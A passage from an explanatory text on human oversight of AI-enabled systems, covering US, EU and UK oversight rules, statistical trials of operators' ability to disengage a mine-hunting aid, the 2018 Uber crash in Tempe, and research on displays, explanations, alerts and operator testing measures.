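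Michael Horowitz worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official and later wrote up the nine-country experiment on aircraft identification. He told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That incentive protects the principle of reliability better than that of governability, since a weapon can work well in nearly every test and still be hard to stop.

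A Senate panel has tried to define "appropriate levels of human judgment" in law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* lists what the proposed bill would require, including human supervision, a means of intervening or terminating, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of how the system selected its targets. An inspector could check most of these while the weapon is idle, but a weapon that meets every requirement could still leave its operator too little time to exercise judgment.

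The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives a fuller account of what overseers must be able to do. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and many medical devices. Suppliers must design them so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
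- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 14's provision on automation bias is its weakest, because a supplier could argue that a paragraph in the user manual makes people aware of the bias, and even training about it only partly helped in the simulator study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Article 14 also requires, with some exceptions, that two people separately confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it. A second person did not help in the simulator study, but the pairs shared a task, and separate checks might work better.

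The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states backed delaying them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Britain's equivalent for defence is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, the Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI. Version 1.1, dated 13 November 2024, sets the standard as "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. The ministry's wider policy uses the term "meaningful human control", which 42 states endorsed in a joint statement in September 2025.

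| | US Directive 3000.09 | EU AI Act, Article 14 | UK JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Appropriate human judgement over the use of force | Effective human oversight | Appropriate human oversight |
| Scope | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | High-risk systems outside defence | AI in UK defence |
| Legal force | Department policy, with reviews that officials can waive | Law | Ministry policy |
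| Position in late 2026 | 2023 text, with a revision overdue | Main duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Version 1.1 of November 2024 |

A programme could claim to satisfy all three rules by writing "the operator can intervene at any time" in its paperwork, because none of the rules includes a minimum success rate for those interventions.

### Translating "governable"

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) offer a way to close that gap. They build an assurance case, like those Tate describes, on the broad claim that the system will achieve its intended outcomes within its defined scope without unacceptable risk. A principle such as governability then becomes a narrower claim that a trial can support or refute.

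One version of the mine-hunting aid launches the disposal vehicle unless the operator vetoes the launch within 20 seconds. The navy could turn "governable" into testable requirements for this version in five steps.

1. Describe the failure. The ship passes from sand to rock, and the aid begins marking boulders as mines and preparing to launch at them. No alarm sounds, because the aid has not detected its own failure.
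2. Choose the people. They should come from the crews who will use the aid at sea, with the usual training and at an ordinary point in a watch. The engineers who built it know too well what failure looks like.
3. Fix the action and the time limit. The operator must disengage the aid within 20 seconds of the first false launch warning. In the earlier allocation table only the captain could switch the aid off, so the navy must first give the operator that authority.
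4. Set a success rate, for example 95 percent.
5. Set the confidence the trial must provide, for example 90 percent.

The requirement is now that when the aid fails without warning, operators from the fielded population must disengage it within 20 seconds in at least 95 percent of trials, shown with 90 percent confidence. An operator who switched the aid off at every odd label would pass easily, so the navy should add a second requirement that limits how often operators disengage an aid that is working properly.

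The number of trials follows from a short calculation. If operators succeed at a rate *R*, the chance that they succeed in all of *n* independent trials is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *R*ⁿ. To show a success rate of at least *R* with confidence *C*, a flawless run must be long enough that operators who only just reach *R* would complete it with a probability of no more than 1 − *C*:

*R*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*, so *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

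To show with 90 percent confidence that a system succeeds at least 95 percent of the time, the navy needs 45 trials without a failure, since ln(0.10) / ln(0.95) is 44.9. To show 99 percent success with the same confidence, it needs 230.

A flawless run is a harsh test, because good crews will sometimes fail it by bad luck. Crews who really succeed 98 percent of the time have only a 40 percent chance of getting through 45 trials without a mistake. The navy can allow a few late disengagements if it pays for more trials:

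| Late disengagements allowed | Trials to show 95% success | Trials to show 99% success | Chance that 98% crews pass the 95% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 230 | 40% |
| One | 77 | 388 | 54% |
| Two | 105 | 531 | 65% |

### What the trials cost

At 90 percent confidence, the number of consecutive successful trials required is roughly 2.3 divided by the permitted failure rate. Cutting that rate from 5 percent to 1 percent therefore requires about five times as many trials. Each trial takes a long time because the failure must surprise the operators. If they need a four-hour watch to settle into a normal routine, and each watch contains one hidden failure, 45 trials take 180 hours and 230 take 920. The navy would have to repeat the whole set to make the same claim separately for night watches or heavy seas. It would also need many operators, because a sailor who has met one hidden failure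 will look out for the next, and repeated trials with the same few people are not independent.

Splitting the requirement into one part for the machine and one for the operator saves money. A test rig can send the stop command ten thousand times overnight to show that the machine obeys it. The expensive trials then need to cover only what the operator does, and most of them can run in a simulator.

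Designers can compare the requirement with their own estimates before the first trial. In the earlier timing example, the operator took 16 seconds on average to veto a launch and was too late about one time in seven. If disengaging the aid takes as long, operators have about one chance in a thousand of completing 45 trials without a failure. With the same spread of response times, designers would have to bring the average below 14 seconds for operators to act in time in 95 percent of trials, and to about 11 seconds for 99 percent. They may decide to lengthen the window instead.

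Not every principle can go through these steps. A tester can score a disengagement because everyone agrees that the aid had failed. Testers have no agreed answer to check against for proportionality, the legal judgement of whether expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. Cools and Maathuis (2024) report in *Trust or Bust*, a review of 45 papers on autonomous weapons, that attempts to turn rules of engagement and the laws of war into software have mostly failed, and that no practical method reproduces a proportionality assessment. Grading an officer's assessment would be similarly difficult. A trial of the responsibility principle can therefore show whether the officer had the relevant facts and enough time, but it can't show that the decision was right.

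### The case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues that rules of this kind often make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. The policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's errors, although experiments show that people are generally bad at this. Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes officials and the public more willing to accept a flawed algorithm, since an agency can point to the person checking it instead of defending the algorithm on its merits.

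The first part is too sweeping if applied to all oversight. The endoscopists in the clinical data described earlier improved on their AI, and the Swedish radiologists dismissed many of the software's false alarms. But Green is criticising rules that rely on oversight without requiring evidence that it works, and the three rules above fit that description fairly well. The second part is harder to test, since nobody can observe which systems an agency would have rejected without the oversight rule.

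In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, its operator may take the blame for an outcome they had little control over. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Official language can encourage too narrow a view of who is responsible. A defence official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". That is a sound rule against blaming software, but it leaves out the developers who chose the display and the time limit, and the officials who accepted the test results.

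### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the car made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in late 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and at each change it discarded the record of her movement needed to predict her path. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, it waited another second, a delay Uber had built in to prevent needless emergency braking. The alert to the driver sounded 0.2 seconds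 before the impact. Uber also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

Vasquez had been looking at a phone for about a third of the trip and looked up roughly a second before the crash. The board found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact, and it gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its test drivers ineffectively and done too little to counter complacency. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The board also cited Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as factors.

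Only the driver, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

The case fits Elish's account of who takes the blame better than her account of who had control. Vasquez could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. Yet Uber's safety plan depended on drivers staying alert, alone, through long stretches when the car needed no help, and people are known to be poor at that. A trial like the navy's would have put ordinary test drivers on a closed track well into a dull shift, sent a dummy across the road without any alert, and counted how many braked in time. Uber would then have known beforehand what share of its drivers to expect to fail, and Vasquez's conduct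 that night could have been compared with those results.

### Requiring oversight only where it works

One reply to Green is that regulators should accept human oversight as a safeguard only where tests show that it works, which is close to what Green proposes. Under that proposal, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then have to review and approve the case before the agency adopted the system. Tests of the "governable" requirement could supply part of that evidence. If a system failed them, its developer could no longer cite the operator as a reason to accept the machine's faults.

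A failed test does not determine what the navy should do next. The navy might leave the aid ashore, restrict it to sandy channels or let it run without an operator. In wartime there will be pressure to field the system anyway, and that is also when the directive's waiver for urgent military need is available.

A trial cannot decide what success rate is good enough either. If the fleet meets 200 hidden failures a year and operators stop 95 percent of them in time, about ten get through. Those ten would be a nuisance if each wasted a disposal charge, but a catastrophe if each fired a missile at a friendly aircraft. Somebody with the authority to accept that risk has to set the required success rate before the trial begins. The trial also covers only failures that its designers thought of, so a team that had never imagined a pedestrian away from a crosswalk would not have sent out the dummy.

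The result should also affect who takes the blame. A 95 percent pass mark means the navy has accepted in advance that up to one trained operator in twenty will act too late. When that happens at sea, the trial record is evidence in the operator's favour, provided that investigators also ask who approved the pass mark.

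## Designing displays, explanations and alerts

An operator who has 20 seconds to disengage a failing aid must first learn that it is failing, usually from the screen alone. The information on the screen has to be accurate, marked with its uncertainty, relevant to the decision, available in time to act on, and readable by someone who is tired and busy. These requirements conflict, because a full account of why the mine-hunting aid flagged an object might be accurate and relevant, but nobody can read 200 words in the 8 seconds that the operator in the earlier example took to understand a launch warning.

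The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gives an example of hidden uncertainty in which a classifier always returns its best guess, but its operator thinks it can output "I don't know" and so takes every label as a sign that it has recognised the object. Many classifiers score an object against each label they know and convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If the mine-hunting aid has only the labels "mine" and "harmless", an object unlike anything in its training data still gets one of them, perhaps with a high percentage. Designers can add an "unknown" output for such objects, or at least tell the operator that there isn't one.

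### Showing confidence

A confidence figure can direct an operator's limited attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose an aid is right 90 percent of the time overall. Of every 1,000 outputs, it marks 800 as high confidence, and 95 percent of these are right. It marks the other 200 as low confidence, and 70 percent of these are right. The low-confidence outputs contain 60 of the 100 errors. By the condition derived earlier, overruling high-confidence outputs improves accuracy only if operators are more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a right one, compared with about 2.3 times for low-confidence outputs.

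Displaying confidence scores works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that outputs marked 70 percent are right about 70 percent of the time. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites research in which language models often overstated their confidence, particularly on specialised questions. It also cites an experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but did not improve their decisions, because people could not tell which outputs with the same score were right.

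In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that people working with an AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beer or books were favourable, or to answer questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the workers, and the combination did better on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for people alone and 84 percent for the AI alone. But everyone who saw a recommendation also saw the confidence figure, so the experiment can't show how much the figure itself contributed.

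### Setting and grading alerts

An alert reduces a confidence figure to yes or no. The designer chooses a threshold, and the alert sounds whenever the system's estimate passes it. Suppose that one event in 1,000 is a threat, and that the system detects 99 percent of threats and raises a false alarm for 5 percent of harmless events. In 100,000 events there are 100 threats, of which the system flags 99. It also flags 5 percent of the 99,900 harmless events, or 4,995. The share of alerts that are real is

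99 / (99 + 4,995) = 1.9 percent

Detecting more threats hardly changes this, since only 2 percent of alerts would be real even if the system caught every threat. To make half the alerts real, designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent.

They could instead raise the threshold. Suppose a stricter setting detects 90 percent of threats and raises false alarms for 0.5 percent of harmless events. The table also shows a graded alert, which uses both thresholds. It sounds a warning for events that pass the strict threshold and shows a quiet symbol for those that pass only the lenient one.

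| Alert | Threats flagged, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient threshold | 99 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Strict threshold, or the warning in a graded alert | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| Quiet symbol in a graded alert | 9 | 4,495 | 0.2% |

If missing a threat is *r* times as bad as answering a false alarm, responding is worthwhile whenever the probability of a threat is above 1/(1 + *r*). When a miss is a thousand times as bad, that threshold is about 0.1 percent, so the lenient setting seems better if somebody answers every alert. But frequent false alarms make operators less likely to respond. If they act on half the alerts at the lenient setting and 95 percent at the strict one, they deal with about 50 threats at the lenient setting and 86 at the strict one.

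With a graded alert, an operator who has time can also check the quiet symbols. One who is too busy to do so misses nine more threats, no more than would be missed with the strict threshold. The benefit depends on operators using the levels as the designers intended, and responses from Bansal's participants suggest that they may not. Of the 90 people who mentioned using the AI's confidence, 24 had set their own cut-off for trusting it. Most cut-offs were between 80 and 100 percent, but the lowest was 65. Two operators on successive watches could therefore treat the same signal differently unless the navy agrees on a response to each level.

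### Explaining an output

Many designers add an explanation, such as highlighting the part of a sonar image that most influenced the AI's label. They hope operators will spot faulty reasoning and reject the output. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of explainable AI (XAI), pooled 33 studies of classification tasks. People who had AI advice with explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 on the Hedges' g scale described earlier, but they outperformed people who had the advice alone by only 0.09 (95 percent interval 0.01 to 0.16).

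Even this estimate may be too high. The gain was 0.28 in studies at high risk of bias, for example because of unclear random assignment or selective reporting, and 0.05 in those at low risk. When Haag excluded the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07, with an interval that included zero. The gain did not differ significantly between explanations that highlighted influential features, gave similar examples or described what would have changed the output.

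A small average effect can hide larger gains and losses. In two of Bansal's three tasks, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the beer reviews these effects nearly cancelled out, and accuracy was 88 percent with explanations and 89 percent with the confidence figure alone. Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive display, which explained only the AI's answer when the AI was confident and also argued for the alternative when it was not. People agreed less often with the AI's uncertain answers, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because they could not find better answers themselves.

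The clearest success comes from a maze study, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), in which 340 people tried to find the true exit among four. An AI suggested an exit, which was wrong for one maze in five, and half the participants also saw its proposed path drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The drawn path reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, where following a line takes far less effort than solving the maze, but not on small or medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this display followed a wrong suggestion.

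Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by saying that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefits. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance, which fits that account. But the AI explanations in their study always exposed the AI's mistake, and few explanations in real systems do. If the mine-hunting aid highlights an old boiler, the highlight looks much the same as it would on a mine. The operator could check the aid more easily if it displayed the object's measured length next to the raw image and the lengths of known mines.

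### Fluent reasons from language models

Language models can explain an answer in ordinary sentences that are easy to read but often hard to check. The explanation may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues showed 125 high-school graduates AI answers, half of them wrong, to hard science and mathematics problems and asked whether each answer was right. One group saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering.

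| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures do not support this for the traces, which raised acceptance of right answers but left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Presenting both sides had the best result on wrong answers, but its seven-point advantage over showing nothing could be chance, because each percentage rests on only about 100 judgements. More worryingly, participants rated the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had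 written it afterwards. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly reports that people's trust depended more on whether they agreed with a model's verdict than on whether its reasoning was sound.

Explanations may be more useful to experts. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, most of them with advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, did much worse. When its first suggestion was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63 to 80 percent of cases, compared with 25 to 31 percent for the other two formats.

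Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice, because the model was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it gave only a diagnosis. When all the formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. However, it did have an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness, so it is unclear from the trial how much the radiologists gained from reading the reasoning.

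Links to sources also let readers check fluent text. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sources reduced overreliance on wrong answers, and that contradictions within an explanation could also alert people to a problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and again after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But a source can mislead people if it seems to support a wrong answer.

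The risk was in cases where the physician had first answered correctly and the model was wrong. Physicians who thought that none of the sources supported the model kept their own answer in 23 of 25 such cases, while those who thought that at least one did kept it in only 8 of 23. Relying on sources was generally reasonable, since the model was right on 93 percent of questions where most physicians saw support and 66 percent of the rest. But the physicians themselves judged whether the sources supported the model, so some may have seen support because the model's answer had already persuaded them.

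### Showing goals, limits and results

A display can also show what the machine is trying to do and where it works well. The mine-hunting aid might show whether it is about to launch the disposal vehicle or only prepare it, and give a warning such as "Tested over sand. Seabed now: rock." Showing what the machine is about to do addresses the kind of confusion that led to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003.

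Telling operators what an AI doesn't know may not keep them from deferring to it if the rest of the display is persuasive. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had a relevant measure of personality fit for each case and had been told that the AI lacked it. They still agreed with the AI in 77.3 percent of decisions, and in about 81.5 percent when the display included its reasoning. Brief reasoning had nearly the same effect as extensive reasoning. Agreeing with the AI isn't always a mistake, but these participants had a specific reason to think for themselves.

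Showing people how the machine's advice turned out may work better. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model that was always right persuaded them 67 percent of the time and the one that was always wrong 21 percent. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent. People could not tell from the conversation alone which model to trust. The mine-hunting aid could therefore show how many of the last 20 objects it flagged turned out to be mines, although this would leave out the mines it missed.

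### Making operators judge first or slow down

Designers can also change when operators see an AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which are meant to keep people from accepting advice too quickly. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75 percent of cases. Some participants had to answer before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

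When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion picked the right ingredient to replace only 8 percent of the time. The forcing designs raised this to 27 percent, still well below the 49 percent people achieved without AI. The share of participants who followed the AI's mistake fell from 64 to 48 percent. Showing some participants a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure made no significant difference.

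Forcing did not improve overall accuracy, which was 57 percent with it and 56 percent without. Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, these averages imply that when the AI was right, people did worse with forcing (about 67 percent) than without it (72 percent). The doctors in the knee-scan study, who also gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, rejected a fifth of its correct answers. Asking for a judgement first may therefore replace some overreliance with underreliance, which is worthwhile if the errors it prevents are more serious than the ones it causes.

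Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and the more a participant liked or trusted the AI, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. A programme that picks the display operators prefer may therefore make them less watchful. Forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait is impossible when the mine-hunting aid launches after 20 seconds, but an operator reviewing a recorded survey could easily classify each object before seeing the aid's label.

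### A system that earned reliance

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System gained pilots' acceptance with very little explanation. Hobbs and Li list its priorities, in order, as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". The second priority is a rule against nuisance activations, which is why the system waits until after a human pilot would have pulled up. It always responds by rolling the wings level and pulling up at five times the force of gravity, so a pilot who feels the aircraft roll knows what comes next.

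The system entered service on F-16s in autumn 2014, after more than three decades of research. Psychologists have studied it extensively as an example of people working with automation. Hobbs and Li cite research finding that operators' impressions of a system improve as they see it behave the way it was explained to them.

The 13 lives saved by 2023 are strong evidence that the system is useful, but they don't show whether pilots' trust in it is calibrated. Measuring that would also require counts of needless activations, crashes it should have prevented, and flights with it switched off. The task is also unusually well suited to automation, because the ground doesn't move and pulling up is nearly always the right response. A mine-hunting aid has no such simple action that it can safely leave to the last moment.

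### Choosing an algorithm operators can predict

The collision-avoidance system contains no machine learning, so its engineers could specify in advance what it would do in each situation. If an algorithm's behaviour is unpredictable, no display can tell operators in advance what it will do. Its confidence figures may be wrong in the same unfamiliar conditions as its labels, and a language model can give different answers to the same question. Designers therefore have to consider predictability when they choose the algorithm, before they design the display.

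Sometimes this favours the less accurate algorithm. Suppose a hundred of every thousand objects lie on rock. The first version of the mine-hunting aid is 95 percent accurate, and its 50 errors follow no pattern an operator could learn. The second is 93 percent accurate, but 50 of its 70 errors occur over rock. With the second version, operators can ignore the aid over rock and classify those hundred objects themselves. If they are right 89 percent of the time, they make 11 errors there and the aid makes 20 elsewhere. Their combined accuracy is then 96.9 percent, compared with 95 percent for the first version alone. This advantage depends on operators knowing when the ship is over rock and being nearly as accurate there as elsewhere.

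When only an unpredictable algorithm can do the job, engineers can limit its actions. In run-time assurance, a simple monitor that engineers fully understand checks each command from a complex controller and changes any command that would break a safety rule. Hobbs and Li consider this the most likely near-term way to certify advanced control systems, including those that use neural networks. The collision-avoidance system works on the same principle, with the human pilot as the complex controller. The method works only for dangers that engineers can define precisely. A monitor could stop the disposal vehicle from launching while another vessel is within a set distance, but it could not determine whether the object on the seabed is a mine.

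## Testing the operator and the machine together

Engineers can check a safety monitor by running thousands of simulated commands through it, but they need trials with operators to find out whether a sonar operator will notice that the mine-hunting aid has mislabelled a boulder. The answer depends on the operator's attention, training and workload as well as on the software. Early trials are part of developmental testing, which engineers carry out to find and fix faults. Later trials are part of operational testing, in which real users work in realistic conditions and testers judge whether the system is fit for use.

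### The rules and their limits

Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, in effect since 9 December 2024, governs US operational testing of AI. Testers must judge whether users can predict, interpret and react to what the system does, count how often it performs unintended tasks, and evaluate the instructions users receive. Each programme's test strategy must also include a plan for evaluating operator and machine as a team.

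The wording allows a weak test. A crew that notices the aid failing and switches it off could meet the requirement that users be able to "recognize and react to" unexpected behaviour, but might still be unable to find mines without the aid. Testers would have to continue the trial after the switch-off to learn whether the crew recovers. The manual also defines workload as how much work the system can handle, so a tester could report objects per hour without measuring how hard the operator was working.

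The manual requires testers to hold back a set of test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike those in the training data. The same precaution makes sense for people. Sailors who helped develop the display have already seen the aid's typical mistakes, so they should not serve as the test crew.

Besides generative AI, the manual excludes reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) and other "advanced types of AI". The department intends to add them when test procedures mature. It does not seem to have done so yet. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, a list with changes up to July 2026, still shows the original manual without amendments. A language model that drafts plans for officers therefore falls outside the manual, even though test plans must account for "hallucinations", the invented content that language models are known for.

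### Thirteen things to test

Testers can find more detail in a framework on human-systems integration from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which the office lists among the testing resources on its website, ai.mil. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) summarises the framework as 13 concepts, arranged by the stages of a military model of decision-making: observe, orient, decide and act.

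| Stage | Concept | What testers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Observe and orient | Mental models | Check how well operators can predict the system's behaviour |
| | Boundary awareness | Find out whether operators know the system's limits |
| | Situation awareness | Measure it by more than operators' own reports |
| | Information: objectivity | Compare its accuracy and uncertainty with what operators need |
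| | Information: utility | Test whether it helps operators complete their tasks |
| | Information: interpretability | Test whether operators understand it during realistic peaks in workload |
| | Explainable AI | State the definition used, then measure the effect on decisions and mission results |
| Decide | Trust and reliance | Measure trust in different conditions and compare it with the system's performance |
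| | Emergence | Run unscripted exercises and follow up on surprises |
| | Workload | Measure normal and abnormal workload, within safety limits |
| Act | Function allocation | Have the programme submit its allocation with the assurance case |
| | Usability | Evaluate each subsystem in development and the whole system in operational tests |
| | Training quality | Assess it on representative users |

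According to the framework, testers have no off-the-shelf measures for explainable AI or emergence (behaviour that appears only when several systems and people interact), and several other concepts need new questionnaires. Under the framework, programmes should also not promise an objective measure of situation awareness unless they will pay for one.

Testers with little crew time can combine some of these concepts. They can learn about operators' mental models by showing them a sonar image and asking them to predict the aid's label before it appears. Including images of rock also shows whether operators know where the aid stops working.

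The guidebook mainly adds advice about when to test. It recommends that users try the system early and often, while designers can still change it cheaply. It also recommends continuing to test after fielding, because fielded systems will involve combinations of people and machines that no test included, and because people often become less engaged in their work as AI takes over tasks.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers machines that act physically and sometimes need a person to step in, but excludes decision aids that do not physically act. It therefore applies to the version of the mine-hunting aid that launches the disposal vehicle, but not to the version that only labels objects. Testers should run such a machine with and without human involvement, and should include cases where someone is supposed to intervene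 but nobody does. They should also test the transitions between the machine working alone and a person stepping in. For example, if the mine-hunting aid works alone until it meets an ambiguous object, the trial should include that handover while the operator is talking on the radio. The guidebook also notes that measures of how well people and autonomous systems work together are not yet comprehensive or mature.

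### Measuring what operators think and do

Testers can watch what operators do, give them a questionnaire or interview them. Each method suits some concepts better than others.

| | Behaviour | Questionnaire | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Indirect: does the operator choose to use the aid when free not to? | TOAST | "When would you not believe it?" |
| Reliance | Acceptance rate, catch rate, glances at the raw image | Operators' estimates of how often they check | "Why did you accept this label?" |
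| Situation awareness | SAGAT answers, time taken to notice a change | Self-ratings | "What did you think would happen next?" |
| Workload | Speed on a second, minor task | NASA-TLX | "When did you fall behind?" |

In the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which Heather Wojton and colleagues published in 2020, operators rate nine statements from 1 to 7. Four concern how well they understand the system, and five concern how well it performs. Testers should report the two groups separately, since an operator who rates performance high and understanding low trusts the system without knowing its limits. The understanding score is a self-rating, so an operator who is confident but mistaken about those limits can score as high as one who knows them. Testers should therefore add a short quiz on what the system can and can't do.

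Even a good trust questionnaire may not predict reliance. Suppose a trial of the mine-hunting aid gives these invented results:

| Seabed | Aid's accuracy | Average trust score, out of 7 | Outputs that operators followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sand | 95% | 6.0 | 94% |
| Rock | 70% | 3.5 | 91% |

The operators know that the aid is worse over rock, and their trust scores reflect it, but they follow its advice there almost as often as elsewhere. They may be too busy to check, may be no better than the aid at reading a rocky image, or may think the captain expects them to go along with it. More time or a clearer image might help, but telling them again that the aid is unreliable over rock would achieve little. Operators can also trust an aid more than they rely on it, for example when a standing order requires them to ignore it until they have finished their own search.

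In 2023 the Pentagon set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation to develop ways of measuring trust. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues describe its work on AI-enabled weapons in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*. Researchers used a questionnaire written for the purpose to collect data on trust from more than 80 soldiers in table-top exercises, mock battles, simulations and engineering events. They also filmed soldiers using the systems in a live exercise, then set up a virtual experiment with the same terrain, controllers and systems. A live exercise can reveal unexpected problems, which researchers can then reproduce in the virtual experiment. But the summary of this work reports no findings, so it provides no evidence that soldiers' answers predict how they use a weapon.

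The best-known method for measuring situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. Testers freeze a simulation at an unexpected moment, blank the screens and ask the operator questions. A sonar operator might have to say how many flagged objects lie ahead, which of them has the lowest confidence rating from the aid, and whether the ship will pass over any of them in the next five minutes. These questions test whether the operator can perceive the situation, understand it and project what will happen next. Testers score the answers against the simulation's own record.

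Critics of SAGAT object that the freezes interrupt the work and that the questions test memory. An operator who can't recall an object's bearing may have reasonably relied on the screen to show it. The Situation Present Assessment Method avoids this problem by leaving the displays on and timing the answers, on the theory that an operator who understands the situation will answer quickly. But answering while working adds to the workload. Endsley's own 2021 review found that the two methods predicted performance about equally well and that SAGAT detected differences between conditions more often. Both methods carry some risk during a real watch, so they belong mainly in simulators.

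NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), also from 1988, measures workload. After a task, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, they also compare the six in pairs to show which mattered most, and testers weight the ratings accordingly. Many testers skip this step and take a plain average.

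Averaging the six workload ratings can hide an overload. An operator who gives 95 for mental demand and time pressure and an average of 27.5 for the other four has the same overall score as one who gives 50 for everything, but only the first is likely to have stopped checking the aid. Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey argued in 2023 that the combined score is mathematically meaningless because nobody has shown that equal steps on the scales represent equal amounts of workload. Testers can avoid much of the difficulty by reporting the six ratings separately. They should also measure workload by behaviour, for example by having operators press a button whenever a small light comes on. If responses slow from one second to three during a busy spell, the operator has little capacity to spare, even if they report a low workload on the form an hour later.

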